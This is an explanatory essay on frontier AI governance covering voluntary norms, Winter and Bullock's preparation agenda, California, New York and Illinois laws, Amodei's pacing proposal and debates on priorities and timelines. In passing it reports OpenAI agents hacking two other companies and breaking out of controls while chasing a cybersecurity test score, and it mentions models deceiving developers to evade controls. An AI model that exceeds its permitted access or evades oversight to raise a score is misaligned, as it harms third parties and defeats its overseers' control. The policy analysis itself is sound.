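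The useful delay may be somewhat longer. Raschka's calculation uses general benchmark scores, whereas Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. The comparison also starts from the closed model's release, and companies often have better models that they haven't released. Unreleased models found the cryptographic weaknesses, for instance, so it may be considerably more than three months before an open-weight model can find them. But even seven months is short compared with the time it takes to write a standard or pass a law.

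How much it matters that some developers don't follow a norm depends on what the norm is for. Some precautions protect people even if only one company takes them. If OpenAI stops its own agents from hacking into other companies, there are fewer attacks, whatever Moonshot does. But withholding a dangerous method works only until someone else releases it, as the students who copied GPT-2 showed on a small scale. Norms against releasing such methods are worth keeping mainly when somebody uses the delay, for example to repair software before attackers have the same tools.

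Companies that don't follow the norm also weaken it among those that do, because holding back achieves less if a competitor will release the same capability in three months. Under several of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined, companies judge a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. If every company does this, each release makes the next one look more acceptable.

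### Norms as a first draft of law

Supporters of voluntary commitments can accept most of these criticisms and reply that a norm only has to last until legislators can use it. The recombinant DNA pause held for seven months before Asilomar, and within two years the NIH had guidelines tied to research funding. The 2023 White House commitments were explicitly meant to apply only until regulations covered the same issues. The 2026 accord also acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

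Safety frameworks are an example in AI of a company practice that became a legal requirement. In early 2023 no company had published one. By the end of 2025, as Stelling and colleagues describe, the EU's code of practice called for one and California's SB 53 required large developers to publish theirs. The California law allows fines of up to $1 million for violating one's own framework. Legislators could ask for a framework partly because companies had shown they could write one. A company that already follows a practice also has less reason to lobby against a law requiring it, and may even want the law so that its competitors bear the same cost.

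But voluntary promises can also delay a law. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company seem to have taken major action when it has changed nothing. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start, while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu interpreted Sacks's remark to mean that the job was done. If most politicians agree with Sacks, the accord could reduce the pressure for stronger measures.

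Laws that enforce a company's own promises also give it a reason to promise less. A company can be fined if its framework says "we will pause training if a model passes this test" and it doesn't pause, but probably not if the framework says "we may consider pausing". Stelling and colleagues found plenty of such hedged language before any of these fines were possible, and saw some commitments become weaker when companies revised them. A legislature that wants to build on the norm therefore has to specify what a framework must contain, as the EU's code partly does, rather than just require companies to have one.

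## What should governments build before they know what to regulate?

A law that makes companies follow good safety practices has to specify those practices, and nobody is sure what they should be for the most dangerous AI capabilities. But if a government waits until it is sure, control may have become slow and expensive. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments mostly hold off on restricting AI for now, while quickly building the staff, information channels and legal powers to restrict it competently later. Christoph Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI, a research group where Charlie Bullock is a senior research fellow.

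### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock make four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within the next ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
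4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

The second assumption is a reason not to write detailed rules yet. Winter and Bullock give the example of a 1992 American law on home music taping that personal computers almost immediately made mostly obsolete. They think the government's hands-off approach to the early internet has aged better. The fourth assumption is the reason to start preparing anyway. Europe's first harmonised standard for AI took 41 months, which supports that assumption.

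The proposal is "radical" because of its scale. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on preparation. They say that even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would justify its cost a thousand times over in expectation. Suppose a testing agency costs $1 billion and has a 5% chance of helping. Its help would have to be worth $20 billion to break even, and $20 trillion to justify the cost a thousand times over, which is roughly two-thirds of annual American economic output. The agency could be worth that much if it prevented a catastrophe, but not if it only improved the drafting of a law.

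This reasoning would justify almost any harmless measure, so it doesn't help a government choose among them. Money also may not be the main limit, because few people know how to test frontier models, and a senator who spends a year getting one AI bill passed has less time and goodwill left for the next.

### Finding out what the companies know

Winter and Bullock distinguish two legal duties that would produce information. A transparency requirement makes a company publish information, such as its safety framework, so that academics and campaigners as well as officials can examine it. A reporting requirement makes the company send information to a government office in confidence, so it can cover details that would help thieves or competitors if published, such as how the company protects its model weights.

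Reporting can take companies very little effort. The Biden administration proposed a rule that, by Winter and Bullock's estimate, would have had about five companies each email the Commerce Department once every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes, but no affected company objected to the basic idea. Some conservatives objected to the legal basis, the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Officials could use such reports to decide whether a capability had become dangerous enough to need a rule, and which companies the rule should cover. Audits would come next. They cost companies more, but they would let officials check the reports' accuracy.

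Whistleblowers can tell officials what a company leaves out of its reports. California already protects most employees who report that their company is breaking the law, but a dangerous model may be legal. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have legally released a similar model without warning. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, would protect employees who tell an agency about a "substantial and specific" danger even when nobody has broken a law. Companies might face some frivolous lawsuits from former employees, and a badly drafted law could make it easier to take trade secrets, but an agency could decide to investigate before an accident.

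Officials also need to be able to test models themselves. The American testing centre, part of NIST, is not established in statute, so Winter and Bullock want Congress to pass a law establishing it, with more money and a broader remit. They would also subsidise independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost. The government could then decide whether a model had crossed a legal threshold without relying on the developer's word. Hardly anyone opposes this in public, and the Trump administration's AI plan has a section on it, but people in Washington have not treated a Senate bill to require federal testing as having a serious chance of passing.

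Finally, governments would share what they learn. The British and American institutes have already tested some models together before release. Within a government, an agency that understands hacking might need results held by one that understands biology, and they should agree on who may see what before an emergency. Sharing places little burden on companies, but each additional office that holds a secret increases the risk of a leak. If two allies already trust the same test results, they can decide together whether to restrict a model.

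### Being able to act on it

A government that knows which models are dangerous still needs a law that covers them. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model. The final training run of its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. If SB 1047 had become law, the legislature would have had to pass another bill to cover such models. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition as the technology changes.

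This flexibility takes away some democratic control. The $100 million figure was probably there to reassure small companies, and it is less reassuring if officials can change it. The US Supreme Court has also limited how much rule-making Congress can hand to agencies. Winter and Bullock think the flexibility is worth it if the agency's power is narrow and elected politicians supervise it. They also suggest rules that take effect only when a stated event occurs, which would turn the companies' if-then commitments into law.

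Security standards help the government keep dangerous AI models from being released. Asking a company to delay a release achieves little if a foreign intelligence service has already copied the model's weights. Winter and Bullock want the US government to write detailed voluntary standards for physical security and cybersecurity, covering AI companies and their suppliers. The government could make compliance a condition of federal grants and contracts, as the Defense Department does for some of its suppliers. It has decades of experience with classified information and knows more than companies do about what foreign spies want.

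Winter and Bullock's least convincing cost estimate is that this would not burden companies much. Protecting a model from a determined foreign government can require isolated computers, background checks and strict limits on who can work with it, all of which slow research. If the standards are voluntary, the companies that would find them most expensive can ignore them.

Winter and Bullock think hiring matters most because every other measure depends on it. They want governments to employ more AI experts than current laws require, so that some are available in an emergency. Governments are far from doing this. Private companies can pay top researchers hundreds or thousands of times a government salary, and Bullock (2026) mentions offers from Meta in the billions of dollars. Britain's AI Security Institute gets about ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, but Winter and Bullock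 think even that is far too little.

More money for salaries would help governments hire specialists. Proposals for the US also include a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency, and making it easier for company employees to transfer temporarily into government. Proposals for the EU include faster hiring and less pressure to balance the nationalities of the staff. A team of 200 specialists at $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year, which is small for a national government. Keeping them may be harder than paying them, because people with rare skills don't usually want to sit idle until a crisis.

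Winter and Bullock also warn Congress against blocking state AI laws before it has a federal law to replace them. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so a premature block could last for years. If states remain free to pass their own laws, companies may have to follow several sets of rules, but Congress can still override the bad ones once it identifies them.

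### The case for leaving AI alone

Adam Thierer, an American libertarian policy analyst, has long argued for "permissionless innovation", the freedom to try new technology without asking first. The government would enforce existing laws, such as those against fraud and negligence, and help industry write voluntary standards.

The case for permissionless innovation looks strongest when the losses from regulation are hard to see. Victims complain when a regulator approves a harmful product, but the people who would have benefited from a blocked product never find out, so officials have an incentive to be too strict. Nuclear power may be an example. Winter and Bullock accept that heavy regulation arguably made it too expensive to compete, and that air pollution from other fuels has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people as a result. Rules are also hard to remove once a bureaucracy and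 an industry have adapted to them. Even an agency that only gathers information at first will have staff, a budget and a reason to look for something to regulate.

Winter and Bullock reply that people who hold this view usually assume, without saying so, that AI won't become extremely powerful. Almost nobody thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes anywhere near as important to national security, the government will get involved even if libertarians object, and it will do more damage if it doesn't know what it's doing.

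The comparison with nuclear weapons shows only that some technologies need government control. Electricity transformed industry and war, yet governments never had to decide who could possess it. Someone who expects AI to be more like electricity can reasonably reject the third assumption, but they would have to be quite confident, because the lightest measures, such as an occasional email to the Commerce Department, are a very small burden compared with the regulation of nuclear power.

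### The case for limits now

Other critics think preparation is too weak. The strictest version of the precautionary principle would forbid companies from building transformative AI until they could prove it was safe. Winter and Bullock reject this because it ignores the harm that regulation itself can do. They have more sympathy for the EU's version, which weighs the drawbacks of acting against those of not acting.

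They also consider the argument that, because extinction can't be undone, even a small chance of it might outweigh a large chance of any ordinary benefit. They think this is sound in theory but doesn't settle what to do, because advanced AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, and limits in democracies might not reduce the danger if authoritarian countries kept developing it. They add that a ban has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so people who want one should support preparation in the meantime.

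Critics don't need the extinction argument to make a good case for acting now, because the shortage of time may be reason enough. The power to regulate later is useless if the danger arrives before anyone can use it. Much of the news since Winter and Bullock published their essay in April 2026 has been alarming. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI revealed in July that its agents had hacked a second company, Modal Labs, as well as Hugging Face. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that in November the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

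*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing to 50 isn't enough because the driver can't see the edge. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) explains how stopping might work. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China.

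Winter and Bullock disagree with these critics partly about timing. They accept that strict regulation could become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. Christiano and Lifland think that point has arrived. Radical optionality has no general rule for recognising when it has, and a reader who replied to Bullock's article called this the harder problem. A government could make the problem smaller by writing the conditions for strict regulation into law in advance, but it would then need to know which capabilities are dangerous, and Winter and Bullock say nobody knows that yet.

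### Industry, politics and abuse of power

AI companies support much of this agenda, which makes some people suspicious, since a company can praise testing and transparency for years without giving up anything important. Bullock answers that companies and the public both gain from a competent government. If an accident or a sudden advance makes voters demand action, an informed agency can write a targeted rule instead of banning far too much, as an uninformed one might. Winter and Bullock also don't want companies to make the final decisions, since companies' duty is to shareholders and no industry group can force a defector to comply. The benefit of a competent government explains why companies might sincerely support preparation, but it doesn't guarantee that the government will ever use its new powers. Companies that welcome an agency now could still lobby against its first serious decision.

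The political will to prepare may not come at all. Winter and Bullock reply that their measures are at least more realistic than a treaty or a ban, and point to the laws that California and New York have passed. There has been less progress in Washington. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that AI legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and could pass something, though the White House may resist. If politicians act only after a disaster, earlier preparation becomes more valuable, because the government would otherwise have to improvise an enormous project. But someone would still have to fund that preparation before politicians are ready to act.

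Winter and Bullock decided against proposing an expansion of emergency powers, such as those in the Defense Production Act, because of the risk of abuse. A government might need such powers to act very quickly if an AI system escaped control. But they cite the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. In their view, the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish an American company for its legal position in a contract negotiation.

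They therefore prefer measures that are hard to turn against citizens, such as a good team of model testers. They also suggest that governments should be allowed to use only AI systems that have been shown in tests to refuse illegal orders. For the powers that remain, they rely on oversight by Congress and the White House. One of Bullock's readers saw a problem with relying on the White House. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Trade Commission, which has policed technology companies, is not independent of the president. If the president is abusing an agency, White House oversight is no protection, and only Congress and the courts are left to stop the abuse.

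### What three states have enacted

American states have passed the closest thing to Winter and Bullock's first measure. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), reports that New York has already opened registration for the companies it covers. Both laws mostly apply to the same few developers:

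| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | A safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
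| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The third law, Illinois's SB 315, is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The California and New York laws rely heavily on what companies report about themselves.

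The fines are small for companies this size. A developer with $500 million in revenue would pay 0.2% of it for a $1 million violation, and the largest developers would pay a far smaller share. The risk of damaging its reputation or having to explain itself in court probably matters more to a company.

There is little evidence yet about how well SB 53 works. Incident reports to California's emergency services office are confidential, and the office doesn't have to publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027. The first public dispute came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had complied with the law. Outsiders could check the release against the framework because the law required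 OpenAI to publish it. But the law also let OpenAI write the framework, so the dispute was about what OpenAI had meant.

The July hacking incident exposes another gap. OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly, but it is not obvious that California's SB 53 would have required a report. Under that law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents broke out while trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test, and nobody was reported hurt.

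The lawmakers behind these three laws don't think the laws are enough. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), they called on frontier developers to agree immediately on a framework for slowing down together. They wrote that a coordinated slowdown is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe caused by the rush to build highly capable AI.

### Building a brake before it is needed

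On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the hacking incident, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

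Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter's signatories want the option to slow down but aren't asking anyone to do so yet. They want this option because each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. Their reasoning is close to Winter and Bullock's, but it concerns the ability to slow down rather than an agency. For example, companies can agree to limit the computing power they use for AI research only if somebody can measure how much each one uses. People could develop and test the measuring equipment now, even if they disagree about when to impose a limit.

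Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further in November and outlined a law. It would have five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk was unacceptable.
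3. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has.
4. Companies would wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. An agency could make the wait much longer.
5. A model that reached certain capability levels could not be trained further or deployed without matching improvements in safety and security.

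The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and states could still pass stricter laws, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and AI's benefits would be large. Anthropic had seemed more open to a pause five months earlier. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) describes the company's June proposal for a globally coordinated slowdown or temporary pause.

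The waiting period is the newest idea in the outline. It is meant to stop AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can keep track of. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait like Anthropic's delayed it by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A much simpler formula shows how this works:

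total delay ≈ *n* × *w* × (1 − *s*)

Here *n* is the number of new models before superintelligence, *w* is the wait for each, and *s* is the speed of research with the old model as a fraction of its speed with the new one. If research runs at 70% of full speed during a 60-day wait, the company loses 18 days. Over seven such waits, it would lose 126 days.

Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and a 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year. Lifland similarly expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He still likes the idea and would make the wait longer. The wait would also give companies practice at slowing down. But someone would have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable and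 when to extend the wait, so Amodei's law would need the testers and adjustable definitions that Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is using regulation to protect itself from competitors. He argued that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that startups can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If compliance cost $5 million a year, for example, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue on it, while a startup with $10 million would spend 50%.

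Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks had argued in September that product liability, not official approval, should discipline AI companies. Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, so the company has a reason to be careful and can choose the cheapest way to do so. Winter and Bullock also want stronger liability law. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and compensation comes too late if the harm is irreversible. Liability is therefore weakest against the catastrophes that Amodei's law is meant to prevent.

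How much of Sacks's criticism applies depends on whom the law covers. Amodei would exempt companies far from the frontier, but improving technology can leave fewer companies exempt. In October Sacks criticised a different bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for treating any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his warning that it would eventually cover much smaller startups. His point about the number is a good one, since Meta's Llama 3.1 had already passed it in 2024. An agency could raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper, though Sacks might not trust it to. Exempting small models would also exempt small open-weight ones, which worry AI safety advocates.

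Karpf wants more regulation than Sacks does, but he too distrusts Amodei's role (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). He agrees that a commercial race can make AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei proposed to slow it down. An industry leader could benefit from rules that keep every company in its current position. Karpf doesn't think the industry should regulate itself.

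This suspicion fits some parts of the outline better than others. Audits and embedded evaluators would be relatively easy for Anthropic, which already has some. The waiting period would be more of a sacrifice, because it would most hurt whichever company has the best unreleased model. Legislators can check for capture without guessing at Amodei's motives by asking what each rule would cost Anthropic, its largest rivals and a new competitor.

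## Which tasks should come first when the arrival date is unknown?

Governments, companies and donors can't do all of this work at once. Experienced people disagree about what should come first, partly because they expect transformative AI at different times. They would still disagree if they knew the date, because it is often unclear whether a task would help at all.

### Goals that could help or harm

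In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose definition of transformative AI became the usual one, estimated at least a 10% chance that such AI would arrive within 20 years. It wanted to fund preparation but found few obvious things to support, according to *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, published under its new name, Coefficient Giving.

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, was looking for intermediate goals, which are concrete aims that would make a good outcome from transformative AI more likely. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, he explains why they were hard to find. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but it might also give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperating. Faster AI progress might make politics less bitter, because a growing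 economy leaves more for everyone, or it might leave too little time to make the technology safe. He called this problem "sign uncertainty" because nobody knew whether the effect would be positive or negative.

Sign uncertainty can make a promising grant nearly worthless. In Muehlhauser's example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. On average it produces 40 units, at $25,000 each. Now suppose that half of that 60% is really a chance of doing 100 units of harm. The average falls to

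0.4 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 10 units

and each unit costs $100,000. The grant is a quarter as good as before, although it is just as likely to succeed.

Whether a policy helps or harms can also depend on when transformative AI arrives. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the restrictions will probably have left China with fewer chips. But if it arrives in 2035, Ord points out, Chinese companies will have had 13 years to build their own chip industry, and the restrictions may have helped China get ahead. According to Ord, White House officials considered this danger when they drafted the rules, but were thinking about earlier arrival dates.

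In 2021 Muehlhauser reported that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field. They agreed on very few, and often couldn't agree whether a given goal would do more good than harm. They also disagreed on more basic questions, such as whether slower AI progress would make a catastrophe less likely. He therefore put much of his funding into research on which goals were worth pursuing, and into training people who could act once that was clearer. One of the few specific goals he was willing to fund was better methods for establishing that an AI system will do what its designers intend.

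In a later forum post as lukeprog, Muehlhauser listed more concrete successes: the network of AI safety institutes, the draft EU code of practice, companies' safety policies and the chip restrictions. He credited them mostly to dozens of people who had worked behind the scenes for years, which is a good argument for training people early. However, one of the four is the policy that Ord thinks may backfire, so achieving a goal doesn't necessarily settle whether it does more good than harm.

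### Should people prepare plans, or prepare themselves?

Dafoe thinks people should mainly prepare themselves. His 2020 essay describes an "asset-decision model", in which research has its effect in two stages. Researchers first build up assets, such as technical solutions, insights, reputations and contacts. Those assets later help a chief executive, a general or a head of state make an important decision well.

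Funders often count only one of these assets, the written answer to a question. That makes sense for a vaccine project, where nearly all the value is in the vaccine, but Dafoe estimates that in AI governance perhaps 80% of the value comes from everything else. For example, a young researcher might write a report on chip exports that hardly anyone reads, then join a trade ministry and, when a crisis comes, be the only person there who understands the subject. Dafoe still thinks funders should judge researchers by their reports, since trying to write a good one is how people learn. The 80% is a rough guess, and he was running a centre that trained such people, which gave him a reason to value training highly.

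The attempt to control nuclear weapons in 1945–46 is his main evidence that detailed plans fail. The novelist H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his ideas helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee an arms race and the need for international control. But when governments tried to negotiate that control, the outcome depended on details that no one could have predicted in 1913, including bargaining over Eastern Europe, Soviet spying, the rules of the new United Nations and American public opinion.

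Individuals mattered too. The most serious proposal, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, relied on the technical brilliance of people such as Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the project to build the bomb, almost stopped the proposal. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations, altered it and, in Dafoe's view, argued for it badly. Dafoe quotes President Eisenhower's maxim that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable", and concludes that the world needs experts on many subjects who can adapt to the situation and whom decision-makers already trust.

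A more successful nuclear example fits his model better. When the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons. Two foundations paid for a group of specialists to study the danger, and its members briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The senators introduced a bill that year to help the former Soviet states secure and dismantle the weapons. Muehlhauser notes that the resulting programme had dismantled more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. The specialists knew the subject and were able to meet with senators, though they had no plan from the 1970s to draw on.

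The failure to agree on international control of atomic energy in 1946 shows how hard the problem was, but not that planning late works better than planning early. Acheson, Lilienthal and their advisers wrote their report in a few months, after the bomb existed, and their plan failed too.

Other people want a specific plan now. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2040: Plan A", which would delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lawfare describes it as a thorough analysis of how policy could achieve this. The AI Futures Project thinks a delay is necessary to keep the disruption from outweighing the benefits.

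By November, Lifland and colleagues at the same organisation wanted the slowdown to start immediately. They argue that companies are not on track to align an AI better than any human at AI research, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. They also think China could probably steal the recipe for training such an AI.

The AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for the option to slow down later. Mowshowitz supports them because he thinks cooperation between companies and governments needs groundwork. If nobody does it beforehand, he expects companies and governments either to fail to coordinate or to use much worse methods.

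Dafoe and the planners disagree less than they seem. His prediction was about plans written many years ahead. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research in 2027 is planning about a year ahead and already knows the leading companies, the main governments and the type of AI. Dafoe's objection therefore gets weaker as the event approaches. It still applies to the later parts of a plan that runs to 2040, but drafting those parts could be useful practice. An official who has worked out how to verify a limit on computing power will know which measurements to ask for, even if the eventual treaty looks quite different.

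People also disagree about where the danger will come from. If a single laboratory is likely to build a superintelligence soon, Dafoe thinks it makes sense to concentrate on the few laboratories that might do it. But AI may instead change the world as the combustion engine did. The engine led to sprawling cities, new kinds of warfare and climate change, and no engineer could have prevented these by being more careful. Handling that kind of change takes people in many institutions. Dafoe wanted a broad mixture of work because he took both possibilities seriously.

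Brundage (2023), in *Scoring Humanity’s Progress on AI Governance*, offers another list of priorities. Brundage, who then worked at OpenAI, graded six areas by how ready he expected the world to be if AGI or superintelligence arrived before 2030:

| Area | What it includes | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Shared understanding | Agreement among governments and the public on what AI could do, good and bad | B− |
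| Regulation | Licences, audits, incident reports | C+ |
| Technical tools | Alignment research, tests for dangerous capabilities | C− |
| Public influence | Ways for citizens to affect companies' decisions | D+ |
| Steering technology | Using AI for defences such as better cybersecurity before attackers use it | D+ |
| Resilience | Protection against fake content and sudden unemployment | F |

Resilience got the worst grade, and tests, standards and company norms do little to improve it. Brundage also called many of the ideas on his list "atemporal", because people should do roughly the same things whatever AI can currently do. If he is right, the arrival date matters more for how urgent these tasks are than for which ones to choose.

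### Asking experts, or reasoning backwards

In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities sent a questionnaire to 229 people it considered knowledgeable about AI governance, and 107 replied. Its report, *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, says that Open Philanthropy commissioned the work to help reduce the lack of clarity that Muehlhauser had described.

The researchers asked respondents how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals, which they defined as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular project. In global health, for example, better or cheaper malaria vaccines would be an intermediate goal. The researchers also asked respondents for their "theory of victory", meaning the main plan by which humanity might manage transformative AI well, and for their estimates of the risk and the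 arrival date.

Rethink Priorities gives a summary of the survey results only to people who request it and agree to rules about sharing it, so outsiders can't publicly check how much the respondents agreed. One of the survey's researchers later wrote, in a forum comment for Rethink Priorities, that the survey came before ChatGPT and might now seem to have odd gaps, though two training programmes were using it as an introduction to the field.

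The results of Schuett's 2023 survey were public, but experts liked 49 of its 50 practices, which is little help to a company that can afford only five. Rethink Priorities asked about funding, which was closer to what a donor needs to know.

Some people doubt that surveys are the right method. A commenter on johnswentworth's *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance* (2023) argues that researchers should find good intermediate goals by reasoning backwards from the desired outcome, such as humanity surviving AI. They would look for the main obstacles, gather information on possible ways around them and invite others to criticize the results.

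If the goal is that no company loses control of a model it uses internally, someone must be able to stop the model and must learn of the danger in time. The company's managers may be reluctant to look for the danger, so it would help if outsiders could examine models before release. This reasoning leads to embedded evaluators, which few people might have listed in 2022. A survey can only rank goals that its designers or respondents have already thought of.

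But Muehlhauser and several others had been trying to reason their way to good goals for years, and he wasn't sure the goals had become much clearer. Each step of an argument can look sensible even though the whole argument misses a side effect. A survey can help find such mistakes by showing, for example, that half the experts think a goal would do harm, so that somebody can ask them why. The reply acknowledges that surveys also let people know what everyone else thinks.

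### Planning with broad timelines

People need to know whether they have time for a governance task. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that they should spread their probability for the arrival of transformative AI over a wide range of years rather than settle on a single date.

Ord argues that well-informed people from different fields disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, and that anyone confident in a narrow range has to assume nearly all the others are wrong. He adds that the forecasters themselves are much less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, is famous for expecting AI early. When Ord wrote in March 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it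 would take more than about 25 years.

Ord also divided Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms:

| When AI arrives | Probability |
|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

A government that prepared only for the likeliest term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

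Ord warns politicians against choosing whichever forecast suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because some experts think it won't. Waiting for AI experts to agree is no better, because they may not agree until AI is already changing the world, when only hurried and crude responses are left.

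Ord first recommends hedging, which means putting more effort into early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. For instance, a foundation that sees a 20% chance of arrival within five years might spend 35% of its budget on that case. Cotton-Barratt's formula supports this kind of adjustment, since fewer people will get the chance to work on early arrival. Ord thinks most governments and academics hedge too little, but he suspects that AI risk specialists may hedge too much, to the point of betting on an early date.

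The specialists' mistake would be harmful if AI came late, because the world would have changed. By 2035 the United States will have had at least one new president. A financial crash could have destroyed some of today's leading AI companies, and mass unemployment could have made voters demand much stricter rules. China could have invaded Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips. Large language models did not exist nine years before Ord wrote. A proposal that depends on the habits of today's companies or officials may be useless by 2035.

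Slow projects, such as founding a research field, training students, or rising through a government department, would also be more worthwhile if transformative AI arrives late. Ord's example is Giving What We Can, which he and William MacAskill started in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities. Seventeen years later, more than 10,000 people had joined, and they had given more than Ord ever could have by himself.

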